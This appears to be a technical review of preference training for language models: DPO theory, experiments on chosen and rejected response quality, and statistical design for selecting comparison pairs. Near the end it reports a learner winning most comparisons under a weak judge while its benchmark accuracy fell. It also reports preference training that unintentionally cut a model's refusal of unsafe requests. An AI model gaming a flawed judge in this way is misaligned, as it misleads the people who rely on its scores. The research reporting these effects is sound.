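The theorem fails for a neural network, which uses the same parameters for all responses. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove nearly the same theorem (the two papers share two authors) and then test it on a language model. After one training step on a single pair, the probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed, as the theorem predicts, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely. After a step on many pairs at once, the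 updates interfered with one another, and many of the chosen responses became less likely.

Responses outside the data can also change for the worse. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models with DPO on a single prompt that called for a one-word answer. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. A language model scores each word by how well the word's vector lines up with the model's internal state. Training on this pair moves the state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction largely cancels what the two words have in common, so the vector for another word, even "Yes", may line up with that direction better than the vector for "No" does.

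The same thing happened with full responses. Razin and colleagues used preference training to try to make Llama 3 8B refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on one test fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented this. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO also lowers the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses on a test set of prompts outside the training set.

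The experiment with bold headings is another counterexample, since the learner wrote 81 headings after training on responses with two or three. The theorem still implies that the data don't directly make a missing response more likely, so whether it becomes more likely depends on how the network generalizes. Kim and colleagues prove that minimizing the DPO loss doesn't determine this either, because a learner that minimizes the loss will still do so after any change that preserves the relative probabilities of the responses in the data. Pan and colleagues see this as a reason to put good responses in the data, whereas Geng and colleagues rely on the network to generalize usefully.

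### The distribution that minimizes the DPO loss

The second theorem describes where DPO would end up if training ran to completion. For a given prompt $x$, let $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ be the frequency of response $y$ among the chosen responses and $\pi_l(y\mid x)$ its frequency among the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues prove that the learner with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

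The symbol $\propto$ means that the right side still needs scaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Their proof uses calculus on functions, but a shorter argument with two responses, $a$ and $b$, leads to the same place. Write $h(y)$ for $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, the quantity that DPO compares between responses. If the chosen and the rejected response come from independent draws, the data contain $a$ over $b$ with frequency $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$ and $b$ over $a$ with frequency $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The loss on these two is smallest when $\sigma(h(a)-h(b))$ equals the share of cases in which $a$ is the chosen one, which requires

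$$h(a)-h(b) = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

Setting $h(y)=\log\big(\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y)\big)$ satisfies this for every pair of responses at once, and solving for $\pi_\theta$ gives the formula.

The theorem has the advantage of not assuming the Bradley-Terry model, but it does assume that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently. They are not independent when a judge picks the better of two notes. Suppose there are three notes, A better than B and B better than C, and the judge sees each pair equally often and never errs. Then B makes up a third of the chosen notes and a third of the rejected ones, so independent draws would pair B with itself one time in nine, but the judge's data contain no such pair. Pairs from two separate models do fit the assumption, including the Qwen pairs that Geng and colleagues used to argue for the opposite view.

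The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a learner that can represent any distribution. In a real dataset, almost every long response occurs only once, so its ratio is zero or infinite, and developers stop training long before the learner approaches the minimum.

Pan and colleagues conclude from the formula that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve. Their clearest case has $\beta = 1$ and rejected responses drawn from the reference model. Then $\pi_l$ cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the learner ends up with exactly the distribution of the chosen responses. But their experiments use $\beta = 0.1$, which raises the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities to the tenth power, and the formula alone then imposes no such limit.

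The formula gives chosen and rejected responses equal roles. Halving a note's frequency among the rejected notes has the same effect on the result as doubling its frequency among the chosen ones. The argument that chosen responses matter more needs the further premise that rejected sets tend to differ in responses that are hardly ever chosen. For example, one set of rejected notes might contain threats to call the police on the drummer, and another might contain insults about her playing. If the chosen notes contain neither, the ratio is close to zero for both kinds of note, and the good notes keep similar ratios whichever set the developer uses. The premise is plausible when the rejected notes are terrible, but less so when they are nearly as good as the chosen ones and overlap with them.

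### When DPO turns into imitation

In the third theorem, the chosen responses stay fixed, perhaps because a person or a stronger model wrote them, and the learner writes a new rejected response at every step. Pan and colleagues show that this form of online DPO is almost the same as SFT on the chosen responses.

If $\beta$ is small, the weight that multiplies the chosen and rejected parts of a DPO step is close to one half for every pair. The rejected part then averages to

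$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

because the learner's probabilities always add up to 1. In words, pushing down every text in proportion to how often the learner writes it has no net effect. What remains of the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]\Big)$$

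which is the SFT loss plus a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model.

This procedure uses no judge. It treats the learner's own note as rejected even when that note is the better of the two, so a learner that already writes better notes than the chosen ones gets worse, as it would under SFT.

The result depends on the weight staying near one half, and a small $\beta$ doesn't guarantee this. If training shifts the log-probability of a 200-token response by 0.1 per token relative to the rejected response, the total shift is 20, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12. The cancellation also requires that the rejected responses be sampled from the current learner, independently of the chosen ones. If they come from a different, weaker model, as in the Qwen pairs, the rejected part doesn't average to zero and the theorem doesn't apply.

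### Five grades of response

Pan and colleagues started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after SFT but before preference training, as Geng and colleagues did. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from another public dataset, Open Assistant 2, and gathered responses from several sources. The Skywork reward model scored every response, and they kept five for each prompt: best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained the learner with DPO on different combinations of these responses.

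The main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares the learner's answers to 805 requests with answers that GPT-4 wrote. The score is the percentage of these comparisons that the learner wins, corrected for the GPT-4 judge's bias toward long answers. Each result is the average of three training runs.

| Chosen and rejected (UltraFeedback) | Reward score of chosen | Reward score of rejected | AlpacaEval 2 |
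|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | | 12.7 |
| Best over high | −0.93 | −3.22 | 33.6 |
| Best over medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 34.2 |
| Best over low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 34.5 |
| Best over worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 36.5 |
| High over worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 30.9 |
| Medium over worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 26.7 |
| Low over worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 25.8 |

Varying the chosen response changed the result by 10.7 points and varying the rejected one changed it by 2.9, even though the average score of the rejected responses varied more (by 5.3, against 4.0 for the chosen ones). Pairs in which the best response was chosen over a high-scoring one had the smallest score gap, yet they outperformed every dataset whose chosen responses were not the best.

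Pan and colleagues write that results show no steady trend as the rejected response gets worse. That is true on Open Assistant 2, where AlpacaEval scores stayed between 19.2 and 20.9. But on UltraFeedback, scores on AlpacaEval, IFEval and MMLU (a test of knowledge in many subjects) all rose each time the rejected response got worse. The effect of the rejected response is small but probably real.

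Even the low-over-worst pairs raised the learner's score from 12.7 to 25.8, more than half of the total improvement. But on Open Assistant 2, they raised the AlpacaEval score to only 15.2 and lowered the IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5.

### Separating quality from the gap

In these datasets, a better chosen response also widens the gap. To separate the two, Pan and colleagues built six more datasets from UltraFeedback, listed here by the quality of their chosen responses, from best to worst.

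| Reward score of chosen | Reward score of rejected | Quality gap | AlpacaEval 2 | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | −6.53 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 81.2 |
| −2.98 | −4.90 | 1.92 | 31.6 | 81.3 |
| −3.56 | −8.08 | 4.51 | 29.2 | 80.5 |
| −3.56 | −4.90 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 80.8 |
| −5.15 | −8.61 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 80.5 |
| −6.59 | −8.08 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 78.0 |

The AlpacaEval scores rise with the quality of the chosen responses, but they don't consistently rise with the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses. Better chosen responses raised the score by 8.7 points at a gap of about 3.5, and by 7.1 points at a gap of about 1.4. When only the rejected responses changed, the wider gap added 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other.

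If the gap stays constant, a better chosen response comes with a better rejected response, so either could explain the gains of 7.1 and 8.7 points. The datasets with identical chosen responses rule out the rejected responses as the cause, because better rejected responses there made the results slightly worse. Pan and colleagues also report gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points from a wider gap at "constant" chosen quality, but in those comparisons the wide-gap dataset also had better chosen responses.

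All six gaps are clear. If the reward scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, a judge would prefer the chosen response 79 per cent of the time even at a gap of 1.34. The experiment therefore supports the claim that widening an already clear gap helps little, but it doesn't test pairs with hardly any gap. Pan and colleagues agree that DPO can learn nothing when the chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution.

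They also tested their theorem about imitation by comparing online DPO with continued SFT on the best responses. On AlpacaEval, online DPO scored 37.6 and SFT 35.8 with UltraFeedback data, and 19.0 and 18.7 with Open Assistant 2 data. On four other benchmarks, the two methods differed by less than a point. Online DPO scored higher in nine of the ten comparisons, so the rejected responses may have contributed a little.

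The score of 35.8 also helps to explain the disagreement with Geng and colleagues. Plain imitation of the best responses nearly tripled the learner's score, so by this measure those responses were far better than what it already wrote. Geng and colleagues deliberately removed such responses, and SFT on the chosen responses in their data made the model worse. Pan and colleagues show that good chosen responses help. This doesn't contradict the claim that a learner can improve without them.

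In Pan and colleagues' own experiments, DPO also gained from more than imitation. Ordinary DPO on the best-over-worst UltraFeedback pairs used the same chosen responses as the SFT run and beat it on all five benchmarks, including by 3.2 points on MMLU, 3.3 on IFEval and 5.1 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. SFT used a different learning rate, which might account for some of the gap.

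In a final experiment, replacing 10 per cent of the pairs with new ones that each included a response from the learner raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the other chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor.

### The AIR experiments

A second group, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reached a similar conclusion about quality in *AIR*, using the same starting model but a different judge. They studied annotations, instructions and response pairs separately. They collected responses from 17 open models, including the learner, and had Llama 3.1 70B give each one a whole-number score from 0 to 9. In most experiments, they trained the learner with DPO on 30,000 pairs and averaged its results over several benchmarks.

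To test quality, He and colleagues sorted pairs by the score of the chosen response and kept the distribution of score gaps between the two responses the same in each group. Training on pairs with a chosen response at 8 or above beat training on pairs with one at 6 or below by 9.35 points overall, and by 17.1 points on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests. He and colleagues credit the competence of both responses, whereas Pan and colleagues would credit the chosen one. The experiment can't separate these explanations because both responses were better in the high-scoring pairs. The groups may also have differed in their prompts, since a prompt that every model answers badly can only supply low-scoring pairs.

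To test the effect of the score gap, He and colleagues compared pairs whose scores differed by 1, by 2 or 3, and by 4 or more. The middle group did best, 1.29 points ahead of the small gaps and 5.42 ahead of the large ones. They suggest that small gaps are noisy and that large ones make the contrast too easy. The loss from large gaps seems to conflict with the small gains that Pan and colleagues found, but the two teams measured gaps on different scales, so a large gap in one study may be moderate in the other.

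Other choices mattered about as much. Asking the judge to score each response on its own gave better training data than showing it both at once (an average of 43.5 against 41.5). Giving it a detailed checklist for the pair lowered the average to 40.3. He and his colleagues also favoured prompts on which different models received similar scores, because the learner then has to pick up finer distinctions. Training on these prompts gave a result 2.2 points higher than training on the prompts that two large models had rated as the best written.

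When the researchers added their recommendations one at a time, using 14,000 pairs, the average over five benchmarks rose at every step.

| Data for DPO | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Ordinary pairs | 40.4 |
| Judge scores each response on its own | 42.2 |
| Moderate gaps | 42.6 |
| Higher-scoring responses | 44.0 |
| One response from the learner, one from another model | 44.6 |
| Prompts with similar scores across models | 45.7 |

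Choosing higher-scoring responses improved the result by 1.4 points here. The 9.35-point difference is between the best pairs and the worst, so a developer who starts with an ordinary mixture has much less to gain.

A developer can't count on the theorem about imitation when working with a stored dataset, because the effects of lowering the probability of a fixed set of old responses don't cancel out. This probably explains a result in *AIR* that seems to contradict the theorem. When every chosen response came from another model and every rejected one from the learner, the learner averaged 15.9 on three benchmarks, compared with 16.9 before this training. It averaged 29.4 when either source could supply the chosen response. He and colleagues suspect that the learner found superficial differences between the two sources and suppressed its own way of writing. Pan and colleagues used nearly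 the same ingredients and matched SFT, probably because their learner wrote new rejected responses as it changed, while He and colleagues collected theirs beforehand and picked out low-scoring ones.

### What a reward model can measure

In both studies, "quality" means a score from another model. This makes it possible to rank hundreds of thousands of responses from many sources, and it supports the practical conclusion that choosing higher-scoring responses improves benchmark results. Pan and colleagues defend their reward model on the same grounds. On 10,000 prompts where the reward model disagreed with a language model acting as judge, they found that DPO worked better with the reward model's ranking.

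But He and colleagues compared labels from Skywork, the reward model that Pan and colleagues used, with labels from Llama 3.1 70B. Llama's labels gave results 1.4 points better on average, even though Skywork scored 94.3 and Llama 84.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of how well models pick the better response. A model can evidently be better at this and still produce worse training data.

The scores are also hard to interpret as amounts of quality. Their zero is arbitrary and can differ between prompts, so a score of −3 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. Ranking five responses to the same prompt avoids this problem, but assuming that a gap of 3.5 always means the same difference in quality does not.

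A more serious worry is that reward models and benchmark judges may share biases. The Skywork reward model picked the responses and a GPT-4 model graded the results, and both may give higher scores for a confident tone or tidy formatting. On UltraFeedback, going from low-quality to the best chosen responses added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval, but only 1.1 on school mathematics, where the answer is right or wrong, and 0.9 on IFEval, where a program checks the response. The large gains from better chosen responses are therefore mostly in scores given by other models. These gains could come from better answers to open-ended requests, which no program can check, or from style.

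Finally, scores for the training responses alone don't show which pairs are weak, because that depends on the learner's own responses. Pan and colleagues don't report a score for the learner's responses. In He and colleagues' study, the learner averaged 6.69, so the chosen responses in the lowest group, which scored 6 or below, were worse than its typical output. That group's 9.35-point deficit is relative to much better pairs, so it is compatible with Geng and colleagues' finding that weak pairs can be better than no preference training.

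## The view that the choice of pairs matters most

Geng et al. and Pan et al. assess a pair mainly by the quality of its responses. A statistician would start from what is still unknown about the reward, because a comparison is useful only if it reduces that uncertainty. If a judge has already chosen the more tactful of two notes a hundred times, another such choice adds very little information, however well written the notes are.

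The choice matters because nobody can pay to label every pair in a large set. Ten items make 45 possible pairs, and 14,000 make nearly 100 million. Guo, Dy and colleagues (2019) wrote *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* with medical data in mind, where doctors who disagree about whether a patient is ill often agree on which of two patients is worse. They took their method from experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing which measurements to make. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, applied the same tools to reward models. They point out that a chess game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about how strong either player is.

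### How much a comparison adds

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features such as tact and brevity, $r(x,y)=\beta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists the response's features and $\beta$ their unknown weights. Two responses with feature difference $d=\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$ then have a score difference of $\beta\cdot d$, and $y_1$ wins with probability $p=\sigma(\beta\cdot d)$. Let $h$ be 1 if $y_1$ wins and 0 if it loses. The log-probability of the label has the slope

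$$\nabla_\beta\big[h\log p+(1-h)\log(1-p)\big]=(h-p)\,d$$

which is how hard, and in what direction, the label pulls on the estimated weights. At the true weights the pulls average out to zero. Fisher information is their variance, and since $h$ has variance $p(1-p)$, a set of independent comparisons has the information

$$\mathcal{I}(\beta)=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top$$

With many comparisons, the inverse of this matrix approximates the variances and covariances of the errors in the estimated weights.

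The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the judge is equally likely to choose either response, and falls towards zero as the outcome becomes certain. The outer product $d\,d^\top$ grows with the square of the difference in features. The formula does not depend on how good the responses are, so on this point the statisticians agree with Geng and colleagues.

With a single feature, the two factors work against each other. Let tact be the only feature and $w$ its weight, so that the score difference is $z=wd$ and the information is

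$$\mathcal{I}(w)=d^2\,p(1-p)=\frac{z^2\,\sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)}{w^2}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $z$ to zero gives $z\tanh(z/2)=2$, so the information peaks at a score difference of about 2.4. The values in the table are for a true weight of 1.

| Score difference | Probability that the better note wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed to estimate the weight to within 0.1 (one standard error) |
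|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.059 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.439 | 230 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.166 | 600 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.045 | 2,240 |

When two notes are equally tactful, the judge is equally likely to pick either one whatever the weight of tact, so the label contains no information about that weight. The self-driving car came close to this case when it asked its owner to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 miles per hour. When the notes differ in tact by 2.4, the judge picks the less tactful one about one time in twelve, and how often this happens depends strongly on the weight. When they differ by 7, the judge picks the less tactful note so rarely that thousands of labels contain only a handful of such choices.

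But the best difference in tact, $2.4/w$, depends on the unknown weight $w$. Someone who assumes a weight of 1 when the true weight is 3 will choose pairs with a score difference of 7.2 and get less than a tenth of the information available. In practice, researchers therefore estimate the weights from a first batch of labels, use the estimate to choose the next batch, and repeat.

### Close calls between very different notes

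With two features, a pair can be a close call and still differ a great deal. For example, if tact and brevity both have weight 1, a very tactful but long note can have the same score as a blunt but short one. The table separates information about the difference between the two weights from information about how large they are together.

| Pair | Difference in tact and in brevity | Win probability | Information about the trade-off | Information about the combined weight |
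|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near twins | 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Tactful and long against blunt and short | 3 and −3 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Somewhat better in both | 1.2 and 1.2 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Far better in both | 3 and 3 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.04 |

The near twins and the tactful-against-blunt pair both have even odds, yet the second pair gives 900 times as much information. If tact mattered slightly more than brevity, with weights of 1.1 and 0.9, the tactful note would beat the blunt one 65 per cent of the time, and a judge's labels would soon show the difference. The more tactful of the near twins would win only 50.5 per cent of the time.

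A dataset made only of such close calls would still give no information about the combined weight. To avoid such gaps, Shen and colleagues use D-optimal design, which picks the set of pairs with the largest determinant of the Fisher information matrix. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. In this example the determinant is the product of the two kinds of information, so it is zero for 100 close calls. It is about 2,470 for 50 close calls and 50 pairs in which one note is somewhat better in both respects. An even split gives the largest determinant for these two kinds of pair, even though a close call has 20 times as much information as a pair of the other kind.

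Searching every possible set of pairs is infeasible, so Guo and colleagues add pairs one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases the logarithm of the determinant. A classical theorem guarantees that this greedy method achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible increase. They sped up the method by using the fact that the same items recur in many pairs, and could then select from more than 100 million candidates in under an hour, whereas a plain implementation would have needed more than ten days.

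Their version leaves out $p(1-p)$, so it needs no guess at the weights, but it also can't distinguish the close call between the tactful and the blunt note from the pair in which one note is far better in both, even though labels for the second pair carry almost no information. Guo and colleagues report that this version did well in earlier tests, ahead of a rule that used Fisher information. Keeping $p(1-p)$ worked better in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

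### Comparisons have to link up

Statisticians often leave out features and give each item its own free score, as rating systems do for chess players. Every difference $d$ then consists of a 1, a −1 and zeros, so no two items are treated as nearly identical, and a comparison is always most informative about its two scores when they are close. But each comparison provides direct information about only those two scores, and what can be learned about the others depends on how the comparisons connect the items.

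For example, the clumsy notes and the fine notes have no common scale until a judge compares a note from one group with a note from the other. A million more labels within each group would not help, because they give no information about the distance between the groups.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how the error depends on the pattern of links. They draw a graph with a point for each item and a line for each pair that someone compares. Its Laplacian matrix is the average of $d\,d^\top$ over the comparisons, which is the Fisher information without the factor $p(1-p)$. The matrix's second-smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$, is zero exactly when the graph falls into separate pieces. For $m$ items and $n$ comparisons, they prove that the standard estimate $\hat r$ of the true scores $r$ satisfies

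$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat r-r\rVert^2\;\le\;C\,\frac{m}{\lambda_2\,n}$$

where $C$ depends on the noise and on how widely the scores can range. The bound holds even for the least favourable scores within that range. A matching kind of lower bound shows that no cleverer estimate could escape the effect of a poorly linked graph.

The shape of the graph makes a large difference in a small example with ten notes of nearly equal quality and a budget of 900 comparisons. If judges compare each note only with its neighbours in a chain, each of the nine links gets 100 comparisons, and the standard error for two neighbours is 0.2. The errors add up along the chain, so the standard error for the first note against the last is 0.6. If judges spread the same 900 comparisons evenly over all 45 pairs, the standard error is 0.2 for any two notes. But if the notes run from very bad to very good, the chain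 is the better way to connect them, because the result of comparing the first directly with the last is nearly certain and so provides little information.

Testing on held-out labels may not reveal this weakness. Shah and colleagues prove that for pairs like those in the data, the squared error in the score differences shrinks as $m/n$ whatever the shape of the graph. A reward model trained on a badly linked dataset might therefore do well on more pairs of the same kind but still score the groups wrongly relative to each other.

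They also compared pairwise labels with numerical ratings, which seem to carry more information. The error shrinks at the same rate with both, apart from a constant factor, so the better format is the one in which people's answers are less noisy.

These guarantees assume that the size of a score difference determines how often the better item wins. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that without this assumption, a connected graph may not be enough. Suppose the better of two notes always wins 70 per cent of the time, however large or small its lead. Comparing every note with one reference note would then show which notes are better than the reference, but not how they rank among themselves. The same design works under Bradley-Terry because an excellent note beats the reference more often than a decent one.

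### Links between prompts

A preference dataset for language models often has only two responses per prompt, so the graph of comparisons consists of thousands of disconnected pairs. A reward model can connect them only because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. For example, if it learns to score tactful notes to neighbours higher, it can do the same for letters of complaint.

Pukdee and colleagues extend the idea of connectivity to this case. Take any two reward functions $f$ and $g$ that the model could learn, and write $\Delta f$ for the difference that $f$ assigns to the two responses in a pair. Their measure is

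$$\lambda_{\mathrm{conn}}=\inf_{f,g}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test responses}}\big[f-g\big]}$$

This measure is low when two reward functions nearly agree on every training pair but disagree about the responses that matter in use. It is equivalent to Shah and colleagues' $\lambda_2$ when each item has its own free score, and it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

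The other quantity in their analysis is the margin, the true score difference between two responses that the reward model has to rank. The model ranks them correctly whenever its error in estimating this difference is smaller than the margin. Their lower bound on accuracy is therefore the share of test pairs with a margin of at least $k$, minus a penalty proportional to $1/(k^2\lambda_{\mathrm{conn}})$, using whichever $k$ makes the bound highest.

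Large margins make ranking easier, because an estimate that is off by 0.6 can still rank two notes that are 2 apart. But labels on pairs with very large margins are so predictable that they do little to reduce that error, so the advice to ask about close calls still holds.

In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues varied the rejected responses from very easy to very hard to beat, and connectivity fell at both extremes. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. Deliberately raising connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough.

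They then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested all of them on prompts from UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

SHP gives higher accuracy than the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But HH-RLHF gives no higher accuracy than PKU-SafeRLHF, even though it has nearly four times the connectivity and a similar margin. UltraFeedback also benefits from matching the test. Four datasets are enough to show that the measure is worth computing, but too few to show how well it predicts accuracy.

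### When no set of scores fits

Everything so far assumes that Bradley-Terry describes the judges. Suppose instead that 70 per cent of people prefer note A to B, 70 per cent prefer B to C, and 70 per cent prefer C to A. If the dataset contains all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are equal, and the model predicts 50 per cent for every pair. If it contains only the pairs A–B and B–C, Bradley-Terry fits them perfectly, with a score difference of 0.85 for each. The model then predicts that A beats C 84 per cent of the time, although 70 per cent of people prefer C. More labels on the same two pairs would make this prediction more precise without correcting it.

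Both results follow from Pukdee and colleagues' theorem that the fit yields the closest preferences that scores can express. Write $\omega$ for the true share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$. The Bradley-Terry loss equals

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=C+Z\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})}\Big[\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega\,\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big]$$

where $C$ and $Z$ don't depend on the scores, and the average gives each pair a weight equal to its frequency in the data. Training therefore works hardest on the commonest pairs, and a pair that never occurs has no weight at all.

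They checked this by distorting simulated preferences so that no scores could fit them exactly, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. After 131,072 comparisons, the model estimated those scores about as well as it did from undistorted data. But its predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the undistorted data. The remaining error comes from the preferences themselves.

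Bradley-Terry fits whenever the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two sources, and the score is then the logarithm of the ratio in Pan and colleagues' formula. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that the score measures quality. A reward model could fit Geng and colleagues' Qwen pairs perfectly and still measure only which texts are more typical of the 3B model than of the 1.5B model. Pukdee and colleagues warn that Bradley-Terry may not fit if someone writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one, because the two are then not independent.

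### Selecting pairs for a reward model

A neural reward model has no ready list of features like tact and brevity, so Shen and colleagues use the inputs to its last layer as features, because the final score is a weighted sum of them. They recompute these features after each round of training.

The researchers tested eight ways of selecting pairs on two datasets, one on harmlessness and one on helpfulness, with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each and took 20,000 of the possible pairs as candidates. They used one of the eight methods to select between 125 and 1,000 of these pairs for labelling, then retrained the reward model. To evaluate the reward model, they had it rank 500 responses to each test prompt and measured how well its ranking matched the true one and how good its top-ranked response was.

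D-optimal selection, with or without an adjustment for the pairs already labelled, did best on both measures, and its results varied less between runs. It worked better with small batches and frequent retraining. The labels came from another reward model that was also used as the ground truth, so the experiment leaves out human inconsistency and label errors, which make comparisons less informative.

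The rules that performed worse used only part of the formula. One took the pairs with predicted outcomes closest to 50–50, and another took those with the largest predicted score difference. Shen and colleagues also let judges compare responses to different prompts, which made every rule more efficient and helped the 50–50 rule most. The formula suggests that this is because two responses to the same prompt with a predicted outcome near 50–50 are often very similar, whereas responses to different prompts nearly always differ in many features.

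The 50–50 rule does much better when items have free scores and cannot be nearly identical. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, simulated the ranking of school essays, with 5 to 25 items and 5 to 30 comparisons per item. Their Bayesian model keeps a range of plausible values for each score and updates it after every comparison. At low and moderate noise, the 50–50 rule, which chooses the pair with the most uncertain outcome, recovered the ranking best and clearly beat random choice. At the highest noise level, where many outcomes are uncertain only because the judging is erratic, a different rule gave a better ranking. It considers both possible outcomes of each candidate pair and picks the pair expected to most increase the spread of the scores relative to their remaining uncertainty.

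Neither rule needed to cover every pair. In 450 comparisons of 15 items, the 50–50 rule left about half of the 105 possible pairs unused. Jayasinghe and colleagues can prove that the model converges on the truth only if every pair keeps coming up, so they made up to a fifth of the choices random. This raised coverage to 72 per cent but did not improve the ranking. The simulated items have no text, however, and 15 items are much easier to link through comparisons than the responses to thousands of prompts.

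Changing how the responses are generated can also improve the links. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) have a model write responses as a branching tree, so that many share an opening and diverge later. Their theory treats the reward model as inferring from one response to another through two kinds of link, comparisons and similarities, with uncertainty accumulating along the way. Trees can reduce this uncertainty by a factor of order $\log n/\log\log n$ for $n$ comparisons, which grows very slowly. On three language tasks, learners trained with tree-structured data won an average of 65 per cent of comparisons against the baselines. This result measures the trained learners rather than the reward models alone, and shared openings may also have helped by confining each contrast to the part of the text that differs.

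### When random pairs do as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues tested selection in online DPO, where the learner keeps writing new responses and a judge labels some of the pairs. They compared random pairs with pairs chosen by one selection method, training four models of up to 7 billion parameters with judges ranging from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. The method first picks the prompts for which the learner's responses are most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implied scores.

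Selecting pairs did not consistently increase how often the trained model's responses beat those of its starting version, and it made each cycle take about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a selection rule can add little because a pretrained model needs only slight adjustment and its own varied responses already make useful pairs.

However, Oh and colleagues' method selects pairs with a large predicted difference rather than D-optimal pairs. This is much like one of the rules that performed worse in Shen and colleagues' experiments, and many such pairs would be too predictable under the Fisher formula. The models in the two studies also had different amounts of prior training. Shen and colleagues trained a small reward model from scratch with few labels, where each label can remove a lot of uncertainty, while Oh and colleagues trained language models that had already had SFT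 on the chosen responses.

Selection did help Gemma 2B keep its accuracy on general benchmarks. When the model trained on random pairs for harmlessness, some runs collapsed, and its average accuracy fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With selected pairs, average accuracy changed by less than half a point. The differences were much smaller for the stronger base models.

### A better estimate and a better learner

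Oh and colleagues also found that a learner could win more than 90 per cent of its comparisons under the weakest judge while its benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. Choosing different pairs cannot correct a judge that rewards the wrong thing, and a design that efficiently learns the judge's preferences will learn its faults along with them.

Even with a perfect judge, the theory guarantees only a good estimate of the reward. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes an adaptation of D-optimal design to DPO, and its guarantee also concerns the error in estimated quantities, not the quality of what the learner writes afterwards. D-optimal design aims to estimate all the weights precisely, including those that no longer matter. It may use labels to determine whether threats are worse than insults, even if the learner writes neither to the drummer.

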